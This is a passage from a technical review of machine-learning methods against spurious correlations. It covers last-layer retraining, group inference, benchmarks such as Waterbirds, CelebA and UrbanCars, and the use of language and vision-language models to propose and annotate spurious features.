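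Balancing the classes also changes the mix of groups. Blond people make up 15% of the CelebA validation set, so drawing half the examples from that class raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 3.0%. In CivilComments, toxic comments divide fairly evenly between those that mention an identity and those that don't, so balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. The three classes in MultiNLI are already the same size, so balancing them leaves the mix of groups unchanged. The table shows the smallest group's share, calculated from the validation counts, and the worst-group accuracies that LaBonte and colleagues report, including for their version of DFR.

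| Dataset | Smallest group, as found | Smallest group, classes balanced | Retraining without balancing | Class-balanced retraining | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 4.7% | 18.6% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% for retraining without balancing. But it was behind DFR by 13 points on CelebA and 6 points on MultiNLI, the two datasets where balancing the classes leaves the smallest group very small.

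LaBonte and colleagues also measured how many worst-group examples retraining needs. They started with a balanced set, which for CelebA had 92 images from each group, and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. With 25% of the worst-group data left, the CelebA set had 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

They report that, on average, the first 25% of worst-group data gave 67% of the gain over ordinary training. But the figures in their table average about 56% (95.1% on CivilComments, 76.5% on CelebA, 44.4% on MultiNLI and 6.7% on Waterbirds).

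The percentages also refer to gains of very different sizes. On MultiNLI, the full gain was less than one point. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with only 2.5% of the worst-group data and 76.1% with all of it, so class balancing accounted for nearly the whole gain. CelebA is more informative because the gain was much larger. Worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about two blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 88.7% with 92. The first 20 or so examples of a rare group can therefore raise accuracy more than the next 70.

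### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Class balancing treats all blond people alike. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, try to pick out the minority examples within each class by using the network's own errors. They train a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training set, then run it on the other 20%. A network that relies on the background will give a low probability to the correct class for a waterbird on land, provided it hasn't already memorised that image. Their method, Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), gives held-out example $i$ the weight

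$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)}{\sum_{j}\beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_j)}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. The setting γ controls how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. At γ = 0, the method only balances the classes. The new last layer φ then minimises

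$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell_i(\phi)+\lambda\lVert\phi-\hat\phi\rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on example $i$ and $\hat\phi$ is the original last layer. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, so that it doesn't sacrifice too much accuracy on the common groups.

For example, take 100 held-out images in roughly the proportions of the Waterbirds training set: 80 landbirds, of which 4 are on water, and 20 waterbirds, of which 1 is on land. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 when the background matches the bird and 0.15 when it doesn't. At γ = 4, the exponential term is $e^{-3.8}=0.022$ for a matching image and $e^{-0.6}=0.549$ for a mismatched one. Dividing each image's term by the size of its class, and then by the total over all images, gives the following shares of the weight.

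| Group | Images | γ = 0 | γ = 4 | γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 76 | 47.5% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Landbird, water | 4 | 2.5% | 28.2% | 43.2% |
| Waterbird, water | 19 | 47.5% | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Waterbird, land | 1 | 2.5% | 28.2% | 43.2% |

At γ = 4 the groups are nearly balanced without any background labels. But the single waterbird on land now carries as much weight as 98 landbirds on land. Qiu and colleagues measure how concentrated the weights are by the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i\mu_i^2$, which falls here from 64 at γ = 0 to about 10 at γ = 4. On the real Waterbirds data, γ = 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the weight.

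The next table compares AFR with ordinary training and DFR. The CivilComments scores are for the version with 16 groups. In the chest X-ray task, the network detects pneumonia in scans from two collections, and the spurious feature is the scan's collection.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
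| CivilComments | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% |

On the X-rays, mean accuracy also fell from 95.3% to 70.1%, which would be a serious loss in a clinic that sees the same mix of scans as in training. AFR takes 6% more computing time than ordinary training, whereas Just Train Twice takes about three times as long.

AFR falls furthest behind DFR on CelebA, because the network makes many mistakes on blond women as well as blond men, and the women outnumber the men by about 14 to 1 in Qiu and colleagues' data. A small γ gives blond men too little weight, while a larger one gives blond women so much weight that accuracy drops on people who aren't blond. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to balance the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86%.

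A better formula is unlikely to close this gap. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to balance the groups as well as possible from only the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it also failed to balance CelebA. If a blond man and a blond woman receive the same prediction, no rule based only on the prediction and the class can distinguish them. The same limit applies to Just Train Twice.

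### Asking for labels where two models disagree

AFR needs a class label for every held-out example. SELF (selective last-layer finetuning), a second method from LaBonte and colleagues, starts with unlabelled held-out data and requests only a few class labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and save a copy of it partway through training.
2. Run both versions on the held-out data, and measure how far apart their predicted probabilities are on each example, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
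3. Ask people for the class labels of the $n$ examples with the largest disagreement.
4. Adjust the existing last layer on those examples, drawing equally from each class.

The reason for using disagreement is easiest to see in a simplified model. Suppose each version's score for an example is $\alpha c+\beta s$ plus noise that both versions share, where $c$ is the value of the core feature and $s$ that of the spurious one. If $\alpha+\beta$ is the same in both versions, whatever one version adds to the weight on the spurious feature it takes away from the core feature. The two scores then differ by

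$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|=|\beta_1-\beta_2|\,|s-c|$$

$s$ and $c$ partly cancel in a majority example, where they have the same sign, and add up in a minority example, where they have opposite signs. With a core value of 2 and a spurious value of 1.5, the two versions differ by $0.5\,|\beta_1-\beta_2|$ on a majority example and $3.5\,|\beta_1-\beta_2|$ on a minority one. These differences are the same whichever version relies more on the spurious feature.

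That is useful on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. Methods such as Just Train Twice assume that the early version is the more biased one. Choosing the examples that the early version got most wrong gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.8% on CivilComments, compared with 79.1% for choosing by disagreement. On MultiNLI, it did better than disagreement, with 73.3% compared with 70.7%.

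| Held-out examples used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Largest disagreement (SELF) | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| All, with groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF comes close to DFR on all four datasets, but the row for random selection shows that disagreement explains only part of this. SELF beats random selection by 2.5 points on average, mostly because of MultiNLI. Random selection also beats class-balanced retraining on CelebA by 6.5 points, despite using fewer images that are no better balanced. Tuning is one likely reason. LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings for both selection methods but did not tune class-balanced retraining. Random selection also varied by 6.4 points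 between runs on CelebA.

SELF doesn't always find many minority examples. On CivilComments, the worst group's share rose from 7% of the held-out data to 24% of the selected examples, but on CelebA it rose only from 1% to 2%. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that group balance alone can't explain the results, and that which examples the method selects also matters.

SELF can use as few as 20 class labels, and LaBonte and colleagues put the total at less than 3% of the held-out class labels. But they tried sets of 20, 100 and 500 labels, and early copies of the model from three points in training. Repeating that search on new data could require up to 1,500 class labels, depending on how much the selections overlap. On Waterbirds, it could mean labelling most or all of the 600 held-out images.

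### The "free lunch" dispute

So far, the last layer has mostly been retrained on extra data. LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether holding back part of an ordinary training set for this step would help. They used class-balanced training throughout, first training a network on 95% of the data and then retraining its last layer on the other 5%, and compared this with class-balanced training on all the data.

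| Dataset | All data used for training | 5% held out for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.4% |

They call this a "free lunch" because it needs no more data or labels than ordinary training, even for model selection. They advise using it when a network does about as well with 5% less training data, and they attribute the worse result on MultiNLI to a shortage of data. They also claim an improvement on Waterbirds, but this table shows none. Another table in the paper gives 77.4% for the best of four ways to split the data.

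The result was puzzling because the 5% had the same imbalance between groups as the rest. Refitting the last layer on data already used to train the network barely changed worst-group accuracy, so using unseen examples seemed to matter.

Hill and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, first hypothesised an explanation based on neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class towards a single average. The majority group dominates that average, so a last layer fitted to the collapsed features would be biased. Features of unseen examples would still be spread out, so refitting on them might lead to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which can be more robust under some conditions.

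To test this, they compared the spread of features within each class to the spread between classes:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, the Σs are covariance matrices and † marks a pseudo-inverse. This number approaches zero if the features collapse, but it did not do so even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The second half of the hypothesis also failed. The refitted layer had still not reached the widest-gap boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, and the size of the gap was a poor predictor of each group's accuracy.

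Hill and colleagues then tested whether the balance between groups could explain the gains. They defined the group ratio as the number of minority examples divided by that of majority examples, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 separately for the training and held-out data. They kept the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, the network that was not refitted also trained on the held-out examples.

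Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. When the ratio was lower, refitting reduced it. A network refitted at a given ratio did about as well as one trained from the start at that ratio. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.99 on CivilComments and about 0.9 or higher on Waterbirds, but it ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. The pattern also held on Waterbirds and CelebA with a transformer in place of ResNet-50.

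This suggests that the earlier methods worked because they improved the balance between groups without labelling them. LaBonte and colleagues used half of the Waterbirds validation set for class-balanced retraining, and that half has equal numbers of each background within each class. AFR's exponential weights favour minority examples. For CelebA and CivilComments, Hill and colleagues argue that refitting a single layer looked better than it would have against a well-trained network. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing examples from the rare class more often, which can badly damage a whole network during long training on these two datasets. Refitting only one layer avoids this damage.

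Results in the earlier paper support this account. Class balancing did not help ordinary training on CivilComments, which scored 63.8% without it and 60.2% with it. LaBonte and colleagues also list a network trained with reweighted classes and stopped early. It reached 78.9% on CivilComments, close to class-balanced retraining, and 76.8% on CelebA, slightly better than class-balanced retraining. However, model selection for that network used group labels.

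Class-balanced refitting is still useful as a second step because the best way to balance classes during full training differs between datasets. Discarding examples from the common class hurts performance on Waterbirds, while drawing the rare class more often hurts it on CelebA and CivilComments. An engineer without group labels can't easily tell which mistake they have made. Hill and colleagues found that refitting brings a badly balanced network up to about the level of the best-balanced one. In a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, the refitted network beat every fully trained network by at least one standard deviation.

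### The labels left in model selection

AFR and SELF fit the last layer without group labels, but both use them to choose settings. Qiu and colleagues tune AFR's γ, λ and stopping point on a group-labelled validation set, which for CelebA has as many labels as DFR needs in total. LaBonte and colleagues tune SELF on half of the validation set. This is normal practice; for example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods that train with and without group labels, and selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy.

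A small fraction of the labels may be enough. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly all of its improvement with 0.5% of the validation labels, which Qiu and colleagues count as five images. DFR fitted to the same images did worse than ordinary training. With very few labels, AFR did much better than DFR on three of the four datasets tested, but DFR overtook it on CelebA as the number of labels grew. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF also still performed well with 1% of the labels, which is 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA.

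Five images are too few to measure worst-group accuracy, since more than half of all random draws of five from the Waterbirds validation set would contain no waterbird on land. The 99 CelebA images would include about one blond man. AFR probably succeeds with five images on Waterbirds because the choice of γ hardly matters there, since every value from 0 to 30 gave a large improvement over ordinary training. On a dataset where the settings matter more, choosing them with a handful of labels could easily result in a bad model.

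Using no group labels at all can give much worse results. Idrissi and colleagues found this when they selected models by average accuracy, though their methods trained the whole network and so could fail in more ways. Class-balanced retraining avoids the problem because it has nothing to tune, but it is less accurate on CelebA and MultiNLI.

A program can also produce the group labels used for model selection. Delzer and Bender tried this with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of a network's decisions to find groups of images that the network classifies for similar reasons. On the Follicles dataset, selecting a model with SpRAy's labels worked about as well as picking one at random. Delzer and Bender suggest that SpRAy may have found a different spurious feature from the one they were testing.

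### Methods that infer the groups

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use no group labels for training or selection. They first train a network for one to three passes over the data, so it learns mainly the easy spurious feature. They then split each class into an "easy" part that the network classified correctly and a "hard" part that it got wrong. Next, they train the network to predict both an image's class and its part, and they can repeat the process.

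If the early network follows the spurious feature in all but a fraction ε of cases, and that feature matches the class in a fraction ρ of the data, the share of minority examples among its mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%, compared with 5% in the whole training set. In their experiments, the hard parts contained 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men.

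The hard part of the blond class may still be mostly women. The easy part contained only 74% of blond women, so if the same rates hold in the training set, the hard part could contain up to 5,900 women and about 1,000 men. AFR has the same problem on CelebA.

For model selection, Garg and colleagues use the lowest validation accuracy across the inferred groups in place of true worst-group accuracy. Across versions of the network from different points in training, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits in which one digit was rare. The early network already classified many of those rare digits correctly, so its mistakes did not identify the groups well.

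Training the whole network, rather than retraining only the last layer, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. With the pretrained feature extractor frozen throughout, the scores fell to 42.3% and 45.2%. Training the whole network took 28 minutes on Waterbirds and 42 on CelebA, so using fewer labels need not take much computing time.

ProME also infers groups, but it uses many more group labels. Wang, Li and colleagues calculate how much closer each training example's features are to the average of its own class than to the other class's average. They split the training set in half at the median and train the network to have a similar loss on both halves. This division is crude because exceptions make up only 5% of Waterbirds and so can be at most 10% of the harder half. ProME then fits a balanced last layer on the whole group-labelled validation set, the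 same labels DFR uses, and selects a network with that set too.

After refitting, the inferred groups made little difference. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. The version with no penalty for unequal losses finished at 90.7%, and the version with the penalty at 90.3%. On CivilComments, refitting reduced the spread between versions from 10.0 points to 0.3. ProME's published scores are higher than DFR's, especially on the 16-group CivilComments (78.7%, compared with 70.1%), but these results make it doubtful that the inferred groups are the reason.

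The last table gives the number of group labels each method uses on CelebA for fitting and selection. It also includes two earlier methods that use none. ExMap clusters heatmaps into groups, then refits the last layer on a balanced set. Its scores come from the comparison by Garg and colleagues. XRM trains two networks on different halves of the data, infers groups from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half, then applies Group DRO. Its scores come from the ProME paper.

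| Method | Group labels for fitting | Group labels for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | 0 | 0 | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Garg and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ExMap | 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| XRM with Group DRO | 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| SELF | 0 | about 9,930 | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| AFR | 0 | 19,867 | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| DFR | 19,867 in total | (same labels) | 92.9% | 88.3% |
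| ProME | 19,867 | (same labels) | 93.1% | 89.3% |

CelebA is again a fairer test than Waterbirds, where the score depends heavily on the data used for retraining. Class-balanced retraining on Waterbirds scores 92.6% with the balanced validation set but only 72.4% with part of the training set. On CelebA, two methods that use no group labels come within about two points of DFR or do slightly better.

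These scores come from different papers with different training procedures, and the CelebA test set has only 180 blond men. At 86% accuracy on that group, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so the ranking of the top few methods is uncertain. Checking whether a label-free method worked on new data would still require some group labels.

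## Many spurious features at once, and models as annotators

Most of the results so far come from datasets with one known spurious feature. Real photographs often contain several, and a fully balanced set needs examples of every combination. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, give the number of groups as

$$K=|\mathcal{Y}|\prod_{m=1}^{M}|\mathcal{S}_m|$$

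where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $M$ the number of spurious features and $|\mathcal{S}_m|$ the number of values that feature $m$ can take. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups. Two classes and ten such features make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, so a set with 100 examples from each would contain 204,800. With 17 features there are more groups (262,144) than CelebA has images (202,599).

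Finding the rare groups is even harder. Suppose each feature matches the class in 95% of cases, as in Waterbirds, and the features are otherwise independent. The rarest group in a class, where no feature matches the class, makes up $0.05^M$ of that class. The last column applies the $n/p$ rule.

| Yes-or-no features | Groups | Balanced set, 100 per group | Rarest group's share of its class | Images to search per class |
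|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 400 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 800 | 0.25% | 40,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,600 | 0.0125% | 800,000 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 204,800 | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 10¹⁵ |

The last row is an extreme case, because many real features have a weaker link to the class. But some combinations, such as women with beards in CelebA, hardly exist.

Marking the images would cost much less than the search. The crowd rates that Oikarinen and colleagues report work out to $0.004 per mark, so marking ten features on 204,800 images would cost about $8,200 with one worker per mark.

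### UrbanCars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features, to test whether suppressing one strengthens a network's reliance on the other. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image shows a car in the centre and a second object to its right, and the spurious features are the background and this second object. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects like fire hydrants, while country cars usually appear on places like forest roads, next to animals like cows.

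Each of the two features matches the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. So of the 4,000 training images in each class, 3,610 have the usual background and object, 190 have an unusual background but the usual object, 190 have the usual background but an unusual object, and 10 have an unusual background and object.

Li and colleagues report how far accuracy on the unusual images falls below average accuracy on the training mix. That gap can shrink just because the average falls, so the table converts their figures to accuracies. "Balanced subset" means training the whole network on the same number of images from each group.

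| Features labelled | Method | Training mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For model selection only | Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Both | DFR | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Both | Balanced subset | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Background only | DFR | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
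| Background only | Group DRO | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Background only | Balanced subset | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object only | DFR | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Object only | Group DRO | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Object only | Balanced subset | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

With labels for only one feature, every method became less accurate on images where the other feature was unusual. Training on a subset balanced by object caused the largest drop, from 82.3% to 32.9% accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds. The background still matches the car in 95% of that subset's 800 images, so the subset does not discourage the network from relying on the background. Li and colleagues calculated the validation score with labels for the same single feature, so it did not reflect the drop.

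Last-layer retraining showed a milder form of the problem. Labelling only the background lowered DFR's accuracy by 2.6 points on images with an unusual object, and labelling only the object lowered it by 4.0 points on images with an unusual background. Accuracy on images where both were unusual still rose, by 10 points in one case and 4 in the other.

With both features labelled, DFR did worse than ordinary training on every kind of image except those with two unusual features. This test was probably unfair to DFR, because Li and colleagues fitted the last layer on a balanced part of the training set. The rarest groups have 10 images each, so that part contains only 80 images, all of which had already been used to train the feature extractor. The UrbanCars validation set is balanced, so refitting on it, as DFR normally does, might well have worked better. A method that fits a separate classifier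 for each combination of background and object reached 89.4% on images where both were unusual, so labelling both features can solve most of the problem.

### Fixes that need no labels for the features

Methods that treat a network's mistakes as the minority group may also find only one feature at a time. After one pass over the UrbanCars training data, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The results of Just Train Twice therefore depended on when the first network stopped training. Stopping after one pass reduced accuracy on unusual objects from 86.4% to 82.6%, while stopping after two reduced accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.3% to 71.3%.

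Later work on last-layer retraining was more encouraging. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) take a fully trained network and, without group labels, fit a new last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss held-out examples in each class. For model selection, they split other held-out data into parts in which the minority groups are more or less common, again without group labels, and choose the model by its accuracy on the part where it does worst.

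Ghaznavi and colleagues tested methods with different amounts of group supervision on images with two independent spurious features. The top half of each image shows a photograph that determines the label, and the bottom half shows a digit or a piece of clothing, coloured red or green. Methods that used group labels had them for the digit-or-clothing feature but not for colour. They report that methods with less group supervision resisted both features better, including the labelled one.

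Starting from a fully trained network may explain the difference from Just Train Twice. At the accuracies in the table, a network with ordinary training would misclassify about 97 of 4,000 new UrbanCars images from one class, drawn in the training proportions: about 34 with an unusual background, 26 with an unusual object, 7 with both and 30 ordinary ones. These mistakes cover both features fairly evenly, whereas an early network's mistakes mostly reflect whichever feature it learned first.

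Networks can also organise their features by attributes nobody labelled. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA and found that people with beards and young people formed separate clusters within the non-blond class. Their method needs no group labels. It removes connections from the network until such clusters break up, and the pruned network can still use the features that separate the classes.

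Training on data with several spurious features doesn't always make a network less accurate than training on data with only one. In *MiMu* (2025), networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and training with both often gave results between those for each feature alone. An engineer who can label only one feature should probably choose the one the network relies on most, then check whether its reliance on the others changes.

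Altering the images can also suppress one feature and leave another in place. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to the ImageNet validation set, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network classified many unrelated objects as cartons. Accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

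They then refitted the last layer on altered images. Replacing textures or backgrounds reduced reliance on them, but the watermark raised carton accuracy by 36 points, compared with 30 after refitting on ordinary images. This may be because the watermark survives both alterations, and style transfer can even make it more visible. The evidence that reliance on the watermark grew is weak, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons and a difference of 6 points is three images.

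Li and colleagues' own method fits a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, and another classifier determines how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars images where both features were unusual, it reached 90.8% accuracy, but only 54.0% with a frozen feature extractor, so most of the improvement depended on training the whole network. The method needs no labels for the spurious features, but someone has to know what they are, and the UrbanCars version also uses outlines of the cars and objects.

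### Language models that propose spurious features

Engineers now use language models to propose candidate spurious features, and vision-language models, which match images with text, to mark which images contain them. People used to do both jobs. Language models can also judge a network's internal features, including those isolated by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the first network's internal activity into many features.

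Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, start with only the names of the classes. Their procedure corrects CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class:

1. Give a language model the class names and ask what tends to appear with each class, such as water with a waterbird.
2. Have the language model write a scene description for each pair of class and proposed feature, including unusual pairs such as a waterbird in a forest.
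3. Encode the descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and learn a projection $P$ that makes descriptions of the same class similar and descriptions of different classes distinct.
4. Apply $P$ to both the images and the class texts, then classify each image by the closest text.

If $u_{a,y}$ is the projected description of class $y$ with feature value $a$, the third step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\underset{y,\;a\neq a'}{\mathrm{mean}}\big(1-u_{a,y}\cdot u_{a',y}\big)+\underset{a,\;y\neq y'}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\max\{0,\;u_{a,y}\cdot u_{a,y'}-m\}$$

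The first term is small when a waterbird in a forest and a waterbird at sea have similar encodings. The second penalises similarity above a margin $m$ between the encodings of a waterbird and a landbird in the same forest. A simpler version collects the text encodings of the proposed features as the columns of a matrix $A$ and removes those directions entirely with the projection $P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$.

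This avoids the search for rare groups, because a waterbird in a forest is as easy to describe as a waterbird at sea. Molahasani and colleagues report that their method achieves higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than other methods that correct CLIP without images. But a language model given only class names is unlikely to propose a spurious feature peculiar to one dataset, such as a watermark on cartons. It may also propose a core feature by mistake, and removing that feature's direction discards evidence the classifier needs.

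Language models don't reliably separate core features from spurious ones. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined lists of visual attributes that help vision-language models recognise new classes. When they asked a language model what a mountain bike looks like, it listed wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. Of the attributes from the language model, 6.06% were spurious, and instructing it to concentrate on the object reduced the share only to 5.76%.

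Removing the spurious attributes by hand raised average accuracy on new classes from 66.1% to 67.7%. Tian and colleagues consider this work too expensive at scale, so they have a multimodal language model pick out the attributes that aren't part of the object. They then treat only the ones that strongly influence the classifier's predictions as spurious.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of how often a model's proposals are right. The researchers collected 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and asked the same model which mistakes were due to a spurious feature. It picked out 1,717 and proposed a feature for each. People reviewed all of these, refined the proposed feature where necessary, and accepted 194 (11%).

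For each accepted case, Yang and colleagues then generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present. This means 7% of GPT-4o's original picks passed both tests. Nobody reviewed the 9,508 mistakes that GPT-4o had attributed to other causes, so the number of spurious features it missed is unknown.

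### Vision-language models that mark the images

Once someone has named the spurious feature, a vision-language model can label it without further training. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP for this in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*. For Waterbirds, they compared each image with texts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water", and assigned the background whose text was closer. The assigned background and the known class together give a predicted group.

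They then trained a classifier on CLIP's frozen image features. Instead of fitting a last layer directly, they adjusted the text encodings that CLIP compares with the image, which changes fewer than 4,096 numbers. Each example in group $g$ has a weight in the loss of

$$w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group, $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct class in that group, and η controls how much extra weight difficult groups receive. At η = 0, the weights simply balance the groups. A further step balances the classes.

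Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP's group labels with those inferred by two other methods and with the true labels, changing only the source of the labels used for training and validation. Annotation accuracy is measured on the group that each method labelled worst. MetaShift is a dataset of images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Source of labels | Annotation accuracy: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Worst-group accuracy: Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
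|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.0% | 97.1% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| Clustering of image features | 17.9% | 62.4% | 13.3% | 47.8% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| Mistakes of a first classifier | 16.1% | 16.5% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 55.6% | 91.6% |
| True labels | – | – | – | 87.1% | 88.3% | 92.3% |

CLIP's labels worked about as well as the true ones on all three datasets. The MetaShift result is weak evidence of annotation quality, since even clustering matched the true labels there despite mislabelling most of its worst group. CelebA is more informative, because training without any group weights gave a worst-group accuracy of only 23.9%. CLIP's annotations there were at least 97.1% accurate in every group, so it labelled at least 1,347 of the 1,387 blond men in the training set correctly and mistook at most about 660 blond women for men. At least two-thirds of the images it labelled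 "blond man" were therefore labelled correctly.

This removes the need for people to label gender, and model selection needs no human group labels either. It scales well to more features, since each one needs only a few more lines of text. But it can't supply examples of groups that are missing from the data.

### Spurious correlations in the annotators

A vision-language model may have learned the same spurious link that the engineer is trying to remove. When Jiang and colleagues used CLIP to classify the birds without further training, its accuracy was 84.0% on average but 43.2% on the worst group. If CLIP infers the bird partly from the background, it may also infer the background partly from the bird, and so tend to label a waterbird on land as being on water. These errors would occur mainly in the minority groups, which may be why annotation accuracy on Waterbirds was only 72.0% in the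 worst group.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably help. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public vision-language models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. None of the models was trained for the task. The first two rows show rank correlations across all the models. The third shows the average change in 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size.

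| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Change when only model size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The average fell on UrbanCars, but the results were mixed, with 12 comparisons improving and 13 getting worse. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. An engineer who chooses an annotator by its overall accuracy could easily pick one that does badly on the worst group.

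The quality of the training data seems to matter more. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the averages cover different model designs, which may explain some of it.

The study tested how well the models classify cars and hair, which is only indirect evidence of how well they mark backgrounds or gender. In the CelebA results of Jiang and colleagues, CLIP marked gender with at least 97.1% accuracy in every group, but its accuracy on hair colour was 82.9% in the worst group. Engineers therefore need to test an annotator on the feature it will mark.

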